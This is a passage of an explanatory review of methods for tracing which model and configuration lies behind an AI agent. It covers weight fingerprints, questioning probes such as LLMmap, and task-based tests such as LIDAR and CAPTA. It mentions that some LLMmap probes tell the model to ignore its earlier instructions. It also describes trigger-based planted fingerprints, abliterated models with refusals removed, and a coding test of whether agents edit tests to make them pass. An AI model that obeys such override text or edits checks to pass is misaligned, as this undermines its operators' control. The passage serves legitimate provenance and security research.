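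Another problem works in REEF's favour. Its three scores for FuseChat, also a combined model, match three pruning scores in the same table to four decimal places. This is probably a copying error, so REEF's claimed success on FuseChat shouldn't count for much. When REEF compared FuseLLM with the two other models whose predictions went into it, the scores were 0.67 and 0.62. These are well above the average for unrelated models but far below the scores for direct descendants, and it isn't obvious where to set a threshold.

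REEF's original tests mostly compare descendants with clear outsiders. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested REEF on the harder task of finding the parent of each of 22 models in a list that included the parent's close relatives. REEF ranked the right parent first for 15 models and in the top three for 21. Its AUC was still 0.95 or 0.97, depending on which wrong candidates were counted. A method can therefore separate true pairs from false ones very well overall and still pick the wrong relative about a third of the time.

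### Tests of independent training

With HuRef or REEF, someone has to decide how high a score must be to count as evidence that two models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces that judgement with a p-value, which is the chance of finding a resemblance at least as strong between two models that began from independent random weights.

The test relies on the order of neurons being arbitrary. A tester measures the similarity of models A and B neuron by neuron, then repeats the measurement with many copies of B whose neurons have been shuffled in ways that leave the model working identically. If the two models trained independently, neuron 7 in A has no particular connection with neuron 7 in B, so B in its original order should resemble A no more than the shuffled copies do. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, its neurons are still in the same order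 as A's, so the original B resembles A more than the shuffled copies do.

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar to A) / (1 + number of copies)

With 99 copies, the smallest possible p is 0.01. Calling a match whenever p is 0.01 or less falsely matches at most 1% of independent pairs. This limit holds whatever text the models were trained on, provided their initialisation and training treated all neurons alike. REEF has no such guarantee, because its error rate depends on which unrelated models a researcher tried.

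Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and found every pair that was not independent. Their tests still worked after fine-tuning on many tokens, but they fail if someone has reordered a descendant's neurons. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second test that first matches neurons by their activity. This test works even if someone deliberately alters the model or changes its architecture, the model's overall design.

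Two models fine-tuned from Llama by unrelated firms will also fail an independence test. More generally, a test that is unaffected by fine-tuning will miss most of what distinguishes one operator's copy of a model from another's. REEF gives Vicuna and Llemma similarity scores within 0.004 of a perfect match with Llama-2-7b, even though the two models come from different developers and serve different purposes.

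### Traces of the first random numbers

A trained model sometimes retains detectable traces of the random numbers it started from. A generator produces these numbers from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that even an untrained model favours some outputs over others, and that the seed determines which. Its test, SeedPrints, puts the same inputs through two trained models, averages each model's outputs, picks out the outputs each favours most, and checks statistically whether the preferences are related.

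SeedPrints reports that its method could tell apart models that differed only in their seed, with the same training data in the same order. The method also linked early versions of a model to later ones, with p-values between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹⁰, and could still do so after further training on very different text. Rival methods failed on the early versions, and their results tended to reflect the training data instead.

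In November 2026, the research group UnemploymentLabs went further and recovered some of the original random numbers. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, explains the method of the group's leader, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher. Some weights belong to symbols that never occur in the training text, so training may leave them unchanged. Their values depend on the seed and on how the graphics chip divided up the work of generating them. If 48 workers share the job, the first worker's numbers land at positions 1, 49 and 97, whereas with 40 workers they land at 1, 41 and 81. Recovering both the seed and the pattern therefore reveals the chip's layout.

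Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 processing units and the newer Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China, have 148 or 152. DePue found Blackwell patterns in six models from four Chinese developers. When he tried to regenerate the numbers on real hardware, a Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit, and a Hopper H100 reproduced the surviving values in the older DeepSeek-V3. The two models share a seed, but neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows, and changing the seed by one eliminated the match.

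DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, so some were bound to fit by luck. He estimated that the best lucky fit would be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, while the strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385. He also checked 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results matched every disclosure, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. A specially configured AMD chip can imitate the Blackwell layout, but DePue ruled out that explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models.

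DePue says that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified his results. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, notes that these researchers are unnamed and that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

Even if the results are right, they identify only the hardware that generated a model's starting values, not who owned it. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the group's statement that the findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or how the developers got access to them. Later training could have used other chips. Many firms rent the same chips, so a hardware match between Marlow's model and Tern's would be weak evidence of a link between their operators.

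The surviving numbers could be more useful for tracing a model's descent. Financial Express reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7-Code consists mostly of weights from the Hopper era, with a small part that matches Blackwell, so the old traces evidently survived in a newer product. If two models contain the same surviving rows, they very likely share a starting point, even if their developers give them different names.

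### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Anyone with the weights can now run such comparisons with free software. In April 2026 the network equipment company Cisco released the *Model Provenance Kit*, which compares two models or scans one against fingerprints of about 150 base models. According to its documentation, the kit first compares metadata from each model's configuration file, such as the number and size of its layers. If the structures match closely enough, the kit reports a confirmed match regardless of the weights.

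That shortcut is hard to reconcile with the warning in Cisco's own announcement that one can't tell from a configuration file whether a developer copied the weights or trained new ones. Cisco says the kit correctly separated OpenLLaMA from Llama 2, so the screen does let some lookalikes through to the next stage. But a model trained from scratch to exactly the same specification would presumably be misclassified as a relative at the first step.

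When the screen finds no structural match, the kit combines five signals from the weights:

| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How alike selected words' embeddings are to one another within each model |
| Embedding norm distribution | How many embeddings are long and how many are short |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The weights of the normalisation layers |
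| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer, from first to last |
| Weight-value cosine | Corresponding layers |

Like REEF, the first signal compares relationships, so the order of an embedding's entries doesn't matter. The third is a plain cosine similarity of normalisation weights, which can be high for unrelated models. Cisco's announcement describes the fifth signal as a direct comparison of weight values, but its documentation describes a comparison of statistics for each layer. Unrelated models should score near 0 in a direct comparison, but not necessarily in a comparison of statistics. The kit also measures how much the two models' vocabularies overlap but leaves this out of the verdict, because unrelated models can share a vocabulary, as StableLM and Pythia do.

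Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and the kit identified 107 of the 111 correctly. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised descendant, including those that another organisation had released under a new name. According to Cisco, the four errors all involved extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a narrower four-layer one, or rebuilding a model's whole vocabulary.

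Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that 98.1% of the matches the toolkit declared were real (its precision) and that it found 94.6% of the related pairs (its recall). Those figures imply one false match and three missed pairs. Cisco's explanation, that the errors came from extreme changes to related models, doesn't quite fit, because such changes can only produce misses.

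One false match in 56 is a rate of 1.8%, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. Even at 1.8%, comparing a model with all 150 in the database would produce two or three false matches on average, though the kit reduces this by skipping models of very different size. Cisco also used a 111-pair benchmark to set the relative importance of the five signals. If those were the same 111 pairs, which seems likely because the number matches, the kit will probably do somewhat worse on new pairs.

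A correct match can also apply to only some of the models that share a product name. A later study by Cisco (2026) examines Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which descend from Alibaba's Qwen and others from Meta's Llama or Nvidia's own base models. Two agents advertised as running on Nemotron could therefore have unrelated weights, and an agent advertised under another name could share ancestry with either of them.

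### When the agent is hosted

None of these tests is possible while the weights stay on the operator's or a model supplier's server, as they usually do. REEF compares models' internal representations rather than their weights, but a hosted agent doesn't return those representations with its answers. The marketplace could compare Marlow and Tern this way only if it knew that both ran on particular open-weight models, or if their operators cooperated.

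With cooperation, simply checking whether the two agents' weights are identical could be more useful than any of the similarity scores. If both agents ran on identical copies of an unpublished fine-tuned model, their operators would very probably have some connection.

The marketplace could require such cooperation for listing, and with a zero-knowledge proof like the one in *HuRef*, the operator wouldn't have to hand over the weights. But a proof about a weights file doesn't show that the agent runs on that file. Marlow's operator could submit a fingerprint from another model and leave Tern running on the old one.

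## Experiments that question the model directly

The marketplace can't inspect Tern's weights, but it can talk to Tern as any customer can. Different models answer the same question differently, and some of those differences persist whatever instructions the operator has given. Most methods that exploit this follow the same steps:

1. Choose a set of questions.
2. Put them to known models, usually many times, and record the answers.
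3. Put the same questions to the stranger.
4. Score the stranger's answers against each model in the record, then pick the best match or, if the method allows it, answer "none of these".

To link Tern to Marlow in this way, the marketplace must collect Marlow's answers before the delisting, because Marlow's operator has no reason to keep a delisted agent available for questions. The marketplace would therefore probably have to question every agent at registration.

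### LLMmap's eight questions

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) try to identify the exact model version behind a chat application. The idea comes from network security, where a tester can identify a computer's operating system from its responses to unusual messages. They presented the work at USENIX Security in 2025, and researchers often compare later methods against it.

A good question for this purpose gets very different answers from different models, but similar answers from one model under different system prompts and sampling settings. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese started with about 50 candidates and repeatedly added the one that improved accuracy most, until they had eight:

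| Question | What differs between models |
|---|---|
| Who created you?* | The name given, right or wrong |
| How do I build a bomb? | The wording of the refusal |
| How large is your training dataset? | The answer, often invented |
| True or false: climate change is a pressing global issue | How the model handles a controversial subject |
| What is your data cutoff date? | The date given |
| Which language model are you exactly?* | The name given, right or wrong |
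| A greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish | The language of the reply |
| Is 9/11 real?* | How the model handles a controversial subject |

The three questions with an asterisk come with text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which reduces the influence of the system prompt.

Asking a model its name helps identify it even though the answer is often wrong, because a consistent mistake is as distinctive as a correct answer. For example, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini gives its name as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly gives Phi.

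LLMmap uses a small neural network to identify models from their free-text answers, which rarely repeat word for word and so can't simply be looked up. An existing language tool converts each question and answer into lists of numbers, and the network learns which patterns belong to which model. To train it, the researchers ran 42 model versions in 75 simulated applications each. They varied the system prompt and sampling settings, and sometimes added retrieved documents or instructions to reason step by step. They tested the network on applications whose system prompts were not used in training.

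LLMmap identified the right version 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with the first three. Its accuracy was lowest on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with closely related ones, such as a fine-tuned copy from another company.

Those are closed-set results. In a second version of LLMmap, the network produces a signature for each model, so a user can add a new model to the record without retraining the network. When tested on models that were absent from its training but had signatures on record, this version named the right model 81% of the time. For models with no signature at all, a separate detector was right in 82% of tests.

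Half of the models in those tests were missing from the record, so guessing would have scored 50%. The proportion would probably be much lower in a marketplace. If one newcomer in 20 ran on an unrecorded model, and the detector made both kinds of error equally often, about 80% of its "unrecorded" verdicts would be wrong.

Pasquini and colleagues found in their own tests that an operator who knows what questions to expect can cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. But the questions can be ordinary ones. Accuracy still reached 90% with 30 everyday requests, such as asking for a film recommendation, and a network trained on the answers. These results are for chat applications, and an agent that spends its time running tools may behave differently.

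### Comparing two sets of answers

LLMmap picks a model from a list. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) instead tests whether two sources of text behave alike, which is closer to the marketplace's problem. Gao, Liang and Guestrin wanted to help customers who pay one company for access to another company's model and can't be sure they are getting it. The tester gives the same prompts, such as requests to continue a Wikipedia passage, to the paid service and to a trusted copy of the model. The tester then measures how far apart the two sets of answers are, using the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

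MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If A and B come from the same source, an answer from A should resemble B's answers as much as it resembles A's other answers, so the MMD should be close to 0. For example, suppose two answers have similarity 1 if they are identical and 0 if not. Asked to flip a coin, agent A says heads 80% of the time and agent B says heads 50% of the time. The average similarity is 0.68 within A, 0.5 within B and 0.5 between them, so MMD² = 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

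Small samples will differ somewhat by chance. One way to allow for this is to shuffle the answers, much as Zhu and colleagues shuffled neurons. This means pooling the answers, splitting them at random into two new groups many times, and counting how often the MMD is at least as large as it was for the real grouping.

A test like this picks up any difference in the answers, including differences unrelated to the model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites *AgentProv* (2026), which found that Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected honest models 67% of the time when somebody had inserted an extra prompt. A mismatch between Marlow and Tern would therefore be weak evidence that they run on different models, because rewriting the system prompt could cause it. A match would be stronger evidence that they run on the same model, provided the marketplace had collected enough answers for the test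 to detect a difference.

### One-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses much shorter answers. Its questions ask for things such as a random number, a favourite colour, a city or a coin flip, with ten tasks in each of four languages. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. When Bruckner asked for a number between 1 and 100 in English, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while the most common answer was 47 from Claude Sonnet 5 and 53 from Llama 3.3.

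Bruckner put these questions to 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Most models answered each question 30 times. This produced about 326,000 answers and cost $34.

To compare two models on a question, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2

P and Q are the proportions of each answer in the two models' outputs, M is the average of P and Q, and H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are. The divergence is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the models have no answers in common. If one model's answer is always 42 and the other's is 42 half the time and 37 the other half, the divergence is 0.81 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.31.

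Averaged over all 40 questions, the distance between two halves of one model's answers was typically 0.14, compared with 0.46 between answers from different models. The AUC was 0.97. At the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, both rates were 7.3%. With only eight questions, or roughly 120 queries, they rose to 10.6%.

Even at 7.3%, the marketplace would get about 365 false matches from 5,000 honest newcomers that all ran on different models from Marlow's.

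The 7.3% is also close to a best case, because both halves of each model's answers came from the same round of collection. When Bruckner compared answers from the same model hosted by different companies, the AUC fell to 0.88. Bruckner also chose the system prompt and switched off the models' reasoning, both of which Tern's operator would control. Bruckner describes the method as robust to paraphrasing but leaves testing that claim to future work.

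Parikh gets a more precise identification out of fewer answers. The questions have the form "Name a poet" or "Name a sound", and the record holds eight answers per question from nearly all of 94 models. For each answer from the stranger, every candidate model receives a score:

log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is how often the candidate gave that answer in the record, N is how many times it answered the question, and V is the number of different answers the models gave between them, plus one. The prediction is the candidate with the highest total. The 0.1 stops a single unexpected answer from ruling a candidate out.

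Suppose V is 20 and the stranger, asked to name a smell, answers "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground). A candidate that gave that answer six times out of eight gets log(6.1/10), and one that never gave it gets log(0.1/10), so the answer favours the first candidate by 61 to 1. A common answer like "lavender" would barely separate them, because most candidates would have given it too.

| Questions, each asked once | Right model out of 94 |
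|---|---|
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 40 | 92.5% |
| 96 | 98% |

Parikh also tried Jensen–Shannon divergence on a similar set of 40 answers, but it identified only 65% of models correctly. Each question had one answer, which hardly gives a distribution to compare.

A system prompt lowers the accuracy somewhat. Parikh asked 14 models 31 questions twice each and identified 98% correctly when there was no system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant." and 86% with a one-line persona called Ava. Asking each question four times raised the last two figures to 94% and 91%. A working agent's instructions could be several pages long, however, and Parikh didn't test anything of that length. When the models were asked again after weeks to three months, 89% of their favourite answers were unchanged.

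Parikh later used the method to audit companies that host models for paying customers. The method is closed-set, meaning it always picks from a fixed list of candidates, and Parikh has not tested a way for it to return "none of these".

### FLIPS and sequences that should be random

*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is designed to recognise a model's configuration rather than the model itself, which the previous two methods try to recognise. It is intended for a regulator that has checked a model with one system prompt and one set of sampling settings, and wants to know whether a deployed service still uses them.

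FLIPS asks a model for 500 symbols drawn at random from a set of two, such as the words "car" and "sun". A program then turns the reply into zeros and ones, so "car sun sun car car car sun car sun sun" becomes 0110001011.

A model that did this properly would give both words the same probability at every step, but models seldom do. For most of the word pairs that Richardeau and colleagues examined, the two probabilities were within a factor of two of each other in fewer than a quarter of the steps. In the other steps the model clearly preferred one word, and its preference depended on its weights, system prompt and sampling temperature.

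FLIPS describes each sequence with 57 statistics. Thirty-one come from tests for random-number generators published by NIST, the US standards agency. One is the length of the sequence, and the other 25 describe how the sequence begins and how each symbol depends on those before it. For example, the switching rate is the share of neighbouring pairs that differ, which is five out of nine in the sequence above. Over 500 fair coin flips it would be about 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so a model that switched 60% of the time would stand out.

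A classifier made of many small decision trees learns the typical statistics of each configuration from about 300 sequences. Given sequences from an unidentified agent, it first picks the base model, and then a second classifier chooses among that model's configurations.

Richardeau and colleagues tested 237 configurations of 25 open-weight models. They ran each model at four temperatures without a system prompt, and at one temperature with four system prompts, for 200 configurations. The other 37 were quantised copies and "abliterated" copies, with weights edited to stop the model refusing requests.

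In the closed-set test, FLIPS identified the right configuration 60% of the time from eight sequences, 77% from 32 and 83% from 64. LLMmap, retrained on the same configurations, reached at most 33%. The comparison is a little unfair to LLMmap, which had 40 training examples per configuration while FLIPS had 300. But LLMmap's accuracy had already levelled off at four questions, so asking more would probably not have raised it to FLIPS's level. Model Equality Testing can also detect some changes of configuration, but Richardeau and colleagues report that it needs 500 to 2,000 queries.

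FLIPS rarely misidentified the base model. When it made an error, it usually confused two configurations of the same model, and it named the wrong system prompt in 17% of tests. Two of the prompts told the model what kind of person it was speaking with, and were identical except that one said "Conservative" where the other said "Liberal". FLIPS recognised configurations with those prompts only 57% and 55% of the time.

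The open-set results are much weaker. Richardeau and colleagues held back a tenth of the configurations and tested whether FLIPS would flag them as new. It flagged 41% of the unseen cases, and only 23% of its flags were correct. In 1,000 tests, 96 of them on unseen cases, that means about 39 correct flags, 57 misses and 133 false alarms. For 91% of the unseen cases, the closest known configuration differed in only one respect, such as the system prompt. Removing these close matches from the record raised the AUC for spotting unseen cases from 0.69 to 0.85.

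The first version of the paper reported much higher accuracy, 96% closed-set and 90% open-set, and Parikh still quotes those figures. They resulted from a mistake. Some NIST tests give no result for certain sequences, and the program filled each gap with the average for that configuration. It calculated the average before separating the training data from the test data, so the filled-in values revealed which configuration a test sequence came from. Without this leak, the original method scored 24.6% from eight sequences instead of 96.2%. The current results come from a corrected and improved version, and the older ones should be ignored.

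### Marks that a developer plants

A developer can also train a recognisable habit into a model on purpose. Pasquini and colleagues summarise one such method, Instructional Fingerprinting, in which Xu and colleagues give a model extra training before release so that it responds to certain trigger questions in a particular way. The developer can later put those questions to a suspect service. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) aims to fit many more of these fingerprints into one model, so that the developer can still use some if others leak.

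This only works if the developer plants the mark and then either runs the check or shares the triggers. A mark in a widely used model would also appear in every agent that runs on it, including Marlow and Tern. A separately marked copy for each operator would be more useful, but most agents run on closed models that many customers share.

### Surviving changes or noticing them

LLMmap and FLIPS have opposite aims. LLMmap's questions were chosen because the system prompt has little effect on the answers, so its fingerprint leaves out most of what the operator contributed. When Richardeau and colleagues tested the published version of LLMmap on abliterated models, it usually identified them as the originals. That is the right answer for a company looking for copies of its model, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether the safety training is still there.

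If Marlow's operator rewrites the system prompt and comes back as Tern, a fingerprint like LLMmap's should still match, but it will also match every honest agent on the same model version. A fingerprint like FLIPS's could rule out many of those agents. However, if it worked perfectly, it would classify Tern as a new configuration, and the marketplace would lose track of Marlow after the operator spent a few minutes editing the prompt.

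FLIPS fails to recognise most new configurations as new and matches them to a similar known one. That flaw might help here, because FLIPS could well match a slightly edited Tern to Marlow. But it would also match an honest agent to Marlow if their prompts happened to be similar, which is quite likely if both operators started from the same template.

More accurate measurement wouldn't remove this difficulty. The change one operator makes between Marlow and Tern may be as big as the difference between two unrelated flight-rebooking agents, and in that case no similarity threshold can distinguish a renamed agent from an unrelated one. The marketplace could use both kinds of fingerprint, first to check that the model is the same and then to compare configurations. That would give it a list of agents worth investigating, but not proof against any of them.

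The usefulness of such a list would depend on whether an agent remains recognisable after its operator rewrites its system prompt, which none of these experiments measured. A suitable test would have several operators write system prompts for the same job on the same model, and then have each rewrite their own. If the rewritten agents still resembled their own originals more than each other, questioning could help to link agents as well as to identify models.

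## Experiments that set an agent a task

Questioning works only on an agent that will answer any question a stranger types. Tern may refuse to discuss anything but flights, and an agent that edits code may write nothing for outsiders except a short report at the end. An observer can still give such an agent a job, or put an obstacle in its way, and record how the agent handles it.

### What a harness hides and reveals

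Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* that the harness between a model and everyone else disturbs a text fingerprint in two ways. The observer sees the model's words mixed with the harness's own messages and tool output. The model also behaves differently, because the harness controls which tools it can use, what it can see of earlier steps, how errors come back to it and when the work stops.

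The harness can have a large effect on how a model behaves. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared the records of ten coding agents working on faults in real software. Claude 3.5 took an average of 33 steps per task in a harness called SWE-agent, but 13 in one called Agentless. Oderinwale also grouped recurring sequences of actions into procedures. Covering 90% of what Claude 3.5 did took 42 procedures in SWE-agent but only one in Agentless, which leads the model through a fixed routine. Someone who did not know about the harnesses could easily conclude that the two records came from different models.

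But a harness also produces evidence that a chat window doesn't. Its log lets a reader check which files an agent opened, whether it tested its work before claiming success, what it did when a command failed, and whether its final report was true. Two agents can make the same correction in different ways. Oderinwale's classifier used habits of this kind to pick the right agent out of the ten 85.7% of the time, though some of those habits came from the harness.

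### A pair of coding tasks

Wang and colleagues designed LIDAR to identify the model behind a coding agent. It is meant for a developer who runs the harness on their own computer but pays a remote service for the model, and suspects that the service has substituted a different one. The developer knows the harness and controls the files and tests, so only the model is hidden.

LIDAR sets three small tasks, each in two versions. In the pair called VERIFY, the agent has to fix a function that mishandles text consisting only of spaces. The first version doesn't mention testing, while the second tells the agent to run the project's tests before finishing and to report the result. Each version starts in a new session with fresh copies of the files.

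Three models handled the first version differently in the OpenCode harness. DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after editing it. MiniMax M3 explained its actions as it went, checked where else the project used the function, and ran the tests successfully without being told to.

One of the things LIDAR records is whether the agent checked its work after the last edit, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The two versions together can give these results:

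| First version | Second version | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Doesn't check, even when told to |
| 0 | 1 | Checks only when told to |
| 1 | 1 | Checks either way |

LIDAR keeps both digits. The difference between them alone would not distinguish an agent that never checks from one that always does.

In the RECOVER pair, the agent's task is to run the tests, correct another function and confirm that the tests pass. In the second version, the first test run fails with a temporary error and a message that it is safe to retry. Some agents retry at once, while others look for a cause or start changing the code. An agent that does not run the tests will not see the error, so LIDAR also records whether the error occurred.

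In the RESOLVE pair, the agent has to convert usernames to lower case without editing the tests. In the second version, one test requires the original capitals, so the agent can't satisfy both the test and the specification. The instructions are to follow the specification and explain the conflict. LIDAR records whether the agent does so and whether it edits the test. Leaving out this pair lowered identification accuracy the most, by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for RECOVER and 2.8 for VERIFY.

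### From six runs to a name

The six runs make up one sample, which LIDAR describes with 272 numbers. Of these, 144 describe details of individual runs, such as the order of edits and checks, or whether a passing test supported a claim of success. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations, across the six runs, of measures such as how often the agent repeated an action. LIDAR leaves out model names, timings and file paths. It first translates each harness's log into common terms, because a shell command might read a file in one case and run a test in another.

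For every combination of model and harness, Wang and colleagues collected 15 reference samples, or 90 runs. LIDAR then measures how far a new sample lies from each reference:

d² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x holds the new sample's numbers, m holds the reference's, and Σ describes how much the numbers vary, separately and together, when the same model repeats the tasks. With only one number, d² is the squared difference divided by the variance. Suppose a model opens four files on average, with a standard deviation of one. An agent that opens six files adds 4 to d². If the standard deviation were two, it would add only 1, because the model's own count often varies that much. Σ also stops LIDAR from counting the same difference twice when two numbers tend to rise and fall together.

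Each model's score combines the distances to its 15 references:

score = log[average of exp(−d²/2t)]

The constant t, which Wang and colleagues set to 4, controls how quickly a reference's influence falls with distance. Before scoring, LIDAR moves each reference three-quarters of the way towards its model's average, so that one odd sample has less effect. It then picks the model with the highest score.

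Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families in three harnesses, and ran three older methods through the same harnesses. The older methods were LLMmap, which identifies chat models from eight questions; Model Equality Testing, adapted to choose the nearest model; and ZeroPrint, which measures how a model's answers change when the question changes slightly.

| Right model out of 24 | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent |
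|---|---|---|---|
| LIDAR | 91.4% | 98.9% | 96.3% |
| Model Equality Testing | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| ZeroPrint | 62.5% | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| LLMmap | 44.6% | 56.7% | 56.1% |

The mini-swe-agent result is the most convincing, because Wang and colleagues had chosen LIDAR's features and settings using the other two harnesses. They still collected new references for mini-swe-agent, so the result doesn't show that references from one harness would work in another.

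LLMmap did far worse here than the 95% it achieved on chat applications. The harness probably explains much of the drop, but LLMmap also had fewer training configurations per model, 20 instead of the original 75. Model Equality Testing did better than LLMmap, but LIDAR still beat it by about 20 points on average. Part of that lead may come from having more evidence, since six coding runs contain many more decisions than a handful of answers.

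LIDAR uses many habits to identify a model. In correctly identified samples, the most informative group of features typically supplied only 10% to 12% of the evidence, and it took 25 to 31 groups to reach 80%. An agent that changed one habit would therefore still have many others that LIDAR could measure.

### Unlisted models and hidden names

For the open-set test, Wang and colleagues kept references for 16 models, used four others to tune a detector, and tested it on the remaining four. LIDAR accepted and correctly named 71% to 76% of samples from known models, depending on the harness. It wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of samples from unknown models. LLMmap wrongly accepted at least 90%, but its detector wasn't tuned on the four extra models.

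This was a hard test because every unknown model belonged to a family already on the list. But four models are too few to predict the result for a fifth. The balance between the two errors also depends on the tuning. With a different division of the tuning data, false acceptances fell to 2.5% on average across harnesses, but correct acceptances also fell, to 59%.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether hiding a model's identity would affect LIDAR, using three GLM and three Qwen models. They first had the service instruct each model to conceal or change its name. LIDAR still identified every sample in OpenCode, but its accuracy in mini-swe-agent fell from 97.2% to 91.7%.

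They then altered the agent's final answer. LIDAR's accuracy did not change in either harness, but Model Equality Testing's fell from 83% to 17% in OpenCode, which is chance level for six models. LLMmap's accuracy there did not fall, but it was already 17% before the change, so this is not evidence that LLMmap is robust.

The alteration was much milder than a paraphrase. It added a notice withholding the model's identity, removed model names and tidied the spacing, but it didn't change the agent's actions and earlier messages, which supply most of LIDAR's evidence. Neither test changed how the agent was supposed to work. VERIFY relies on the fact that one sentence of instruction can change whether an agent checks its work, and Marlow's operator can put many such sentences in a system prompt.

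Wang and colleagues leave three problems for future work: unknown harnesses, agents that pass different steps to different models, and deliberate imitation of another model. Unknown harnesses are the most immediate obstacle for the marketplace, which doesn't know what harness Tern uses. It could place a test order in which a booking page fails once and then works, much like RECOVER. But the marketplace would see only Tern's requests and messages, whereas LIDAR has the complete log.

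### CAPTA and questions of taste

A website that an agent visits has no log of the agent's work and can't ask it arbitrary questions. But it can set a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to let people through and keep programs out. Agents now solve many of these puzzles to get on with their tasks. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) replace the puzzle with multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. They present this as a security risk, because a hostile website that learns an agent's model this way could choose an attack to suit it. The marketplace could use the same test to check Tern.

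The wording of the question matters a great deal. When Yan and colleagues asked four models which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four chose the lion every time. They got very different answers when they offered the same six animals and told the models simply to choose one:

| Answers out of 20 | Zebra | Giraffe | Lion | Elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
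| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Nobody chose the buffalo or the rhino.

The options offered also affect how well a task tells models apart. Asked to pick a shape for board-game pieces, the same four models all chose "meeple", a small wooden figure. When that option was removed, GPT-5.6-Luna almost always chose a knight, Claude Sonnet 5 a thimble, Gemini 3.7 Flash a cone and Kimi K2.6 a car.

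Yan and colleagues automated the search for good questions. They began with 275 and kept the 30 for which seven models suggested the most varied answers. Another model then removed options in stages and kept the changes that made the seven models easier to tell apart. This raised the average accuracy of a single question from 47% to 67%.

CAPTA scores an agent's answers much as Parikh's method does, but adds 1 to each count instead of 0.1. One answer of "giraffe" in the table therefore favours GPT-5.6-Luna over Claude Sonnet 5 by 21 to 3, or seven to one. The actual references used 50 answers per question.

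With ten questions, each answered once, CAPTA identified the right model out of 25 in 99.0% of trials. It had the most trouble with Grok-4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok-4.6, and sometimes confused the two Grok models with each other. It needed 21 questions to reach 99% for every model. The questions worked almost as well on the 18 models not used to design them (98.8%) as on the seven that were (99.7%).

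Those models answered directly, but Yan and colleagues next ran the seven design models inside four agents, OpenClaw, Hermes, Cline and DeepSeek Harness, and had each of the 28 combinations look up the weather. Average accuracy was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30, which they count as three visits of ten questions each. Unlike LIDAR, CAPTA used the same references for every agent, so the website's operator didn't need to know which agent was running the model. But CAPTA had only seven models to choose from, which made the task easier than choosing among 25.

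The harness still affected recognition. With ten answers, CAPTA recognised Claude Sonnet 5 in 67% of trials in OpenClaw, compared with 100% in Hermes. OpenClaw adds a warning that outside content is untrusted, and Yan and colleagues think this may have changed the model's choices. With 30 answers, the OpenClaw rate rose to 96.5%.

Changing the agent's task reduced accuracy only slightly. With references from a neutral request for information, accuracy was 99.8% on the same kind of request, 99.1% when the agent was looking up the weather and 98.9% when the task concerned flights. Answers to individual questions could change much more than average accuracy did. Offered a choice of museum exhibitions, MiniMax M3 most often picked dinosaurs in the neutral setting, but picked something to do with space in nine of ten answers during the flight task. CAPTA remained accurate because its other questions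 were less affected.

The form of the test also affects accuracy. Yan and colleagues asked ten questions at once and compared the answers with references collected one question at a time. Using three batches, they identified the right model only 74% of the time, and one of the seven models was never recognised. When the references were collected in the same batches, accuracy was 99.9%.

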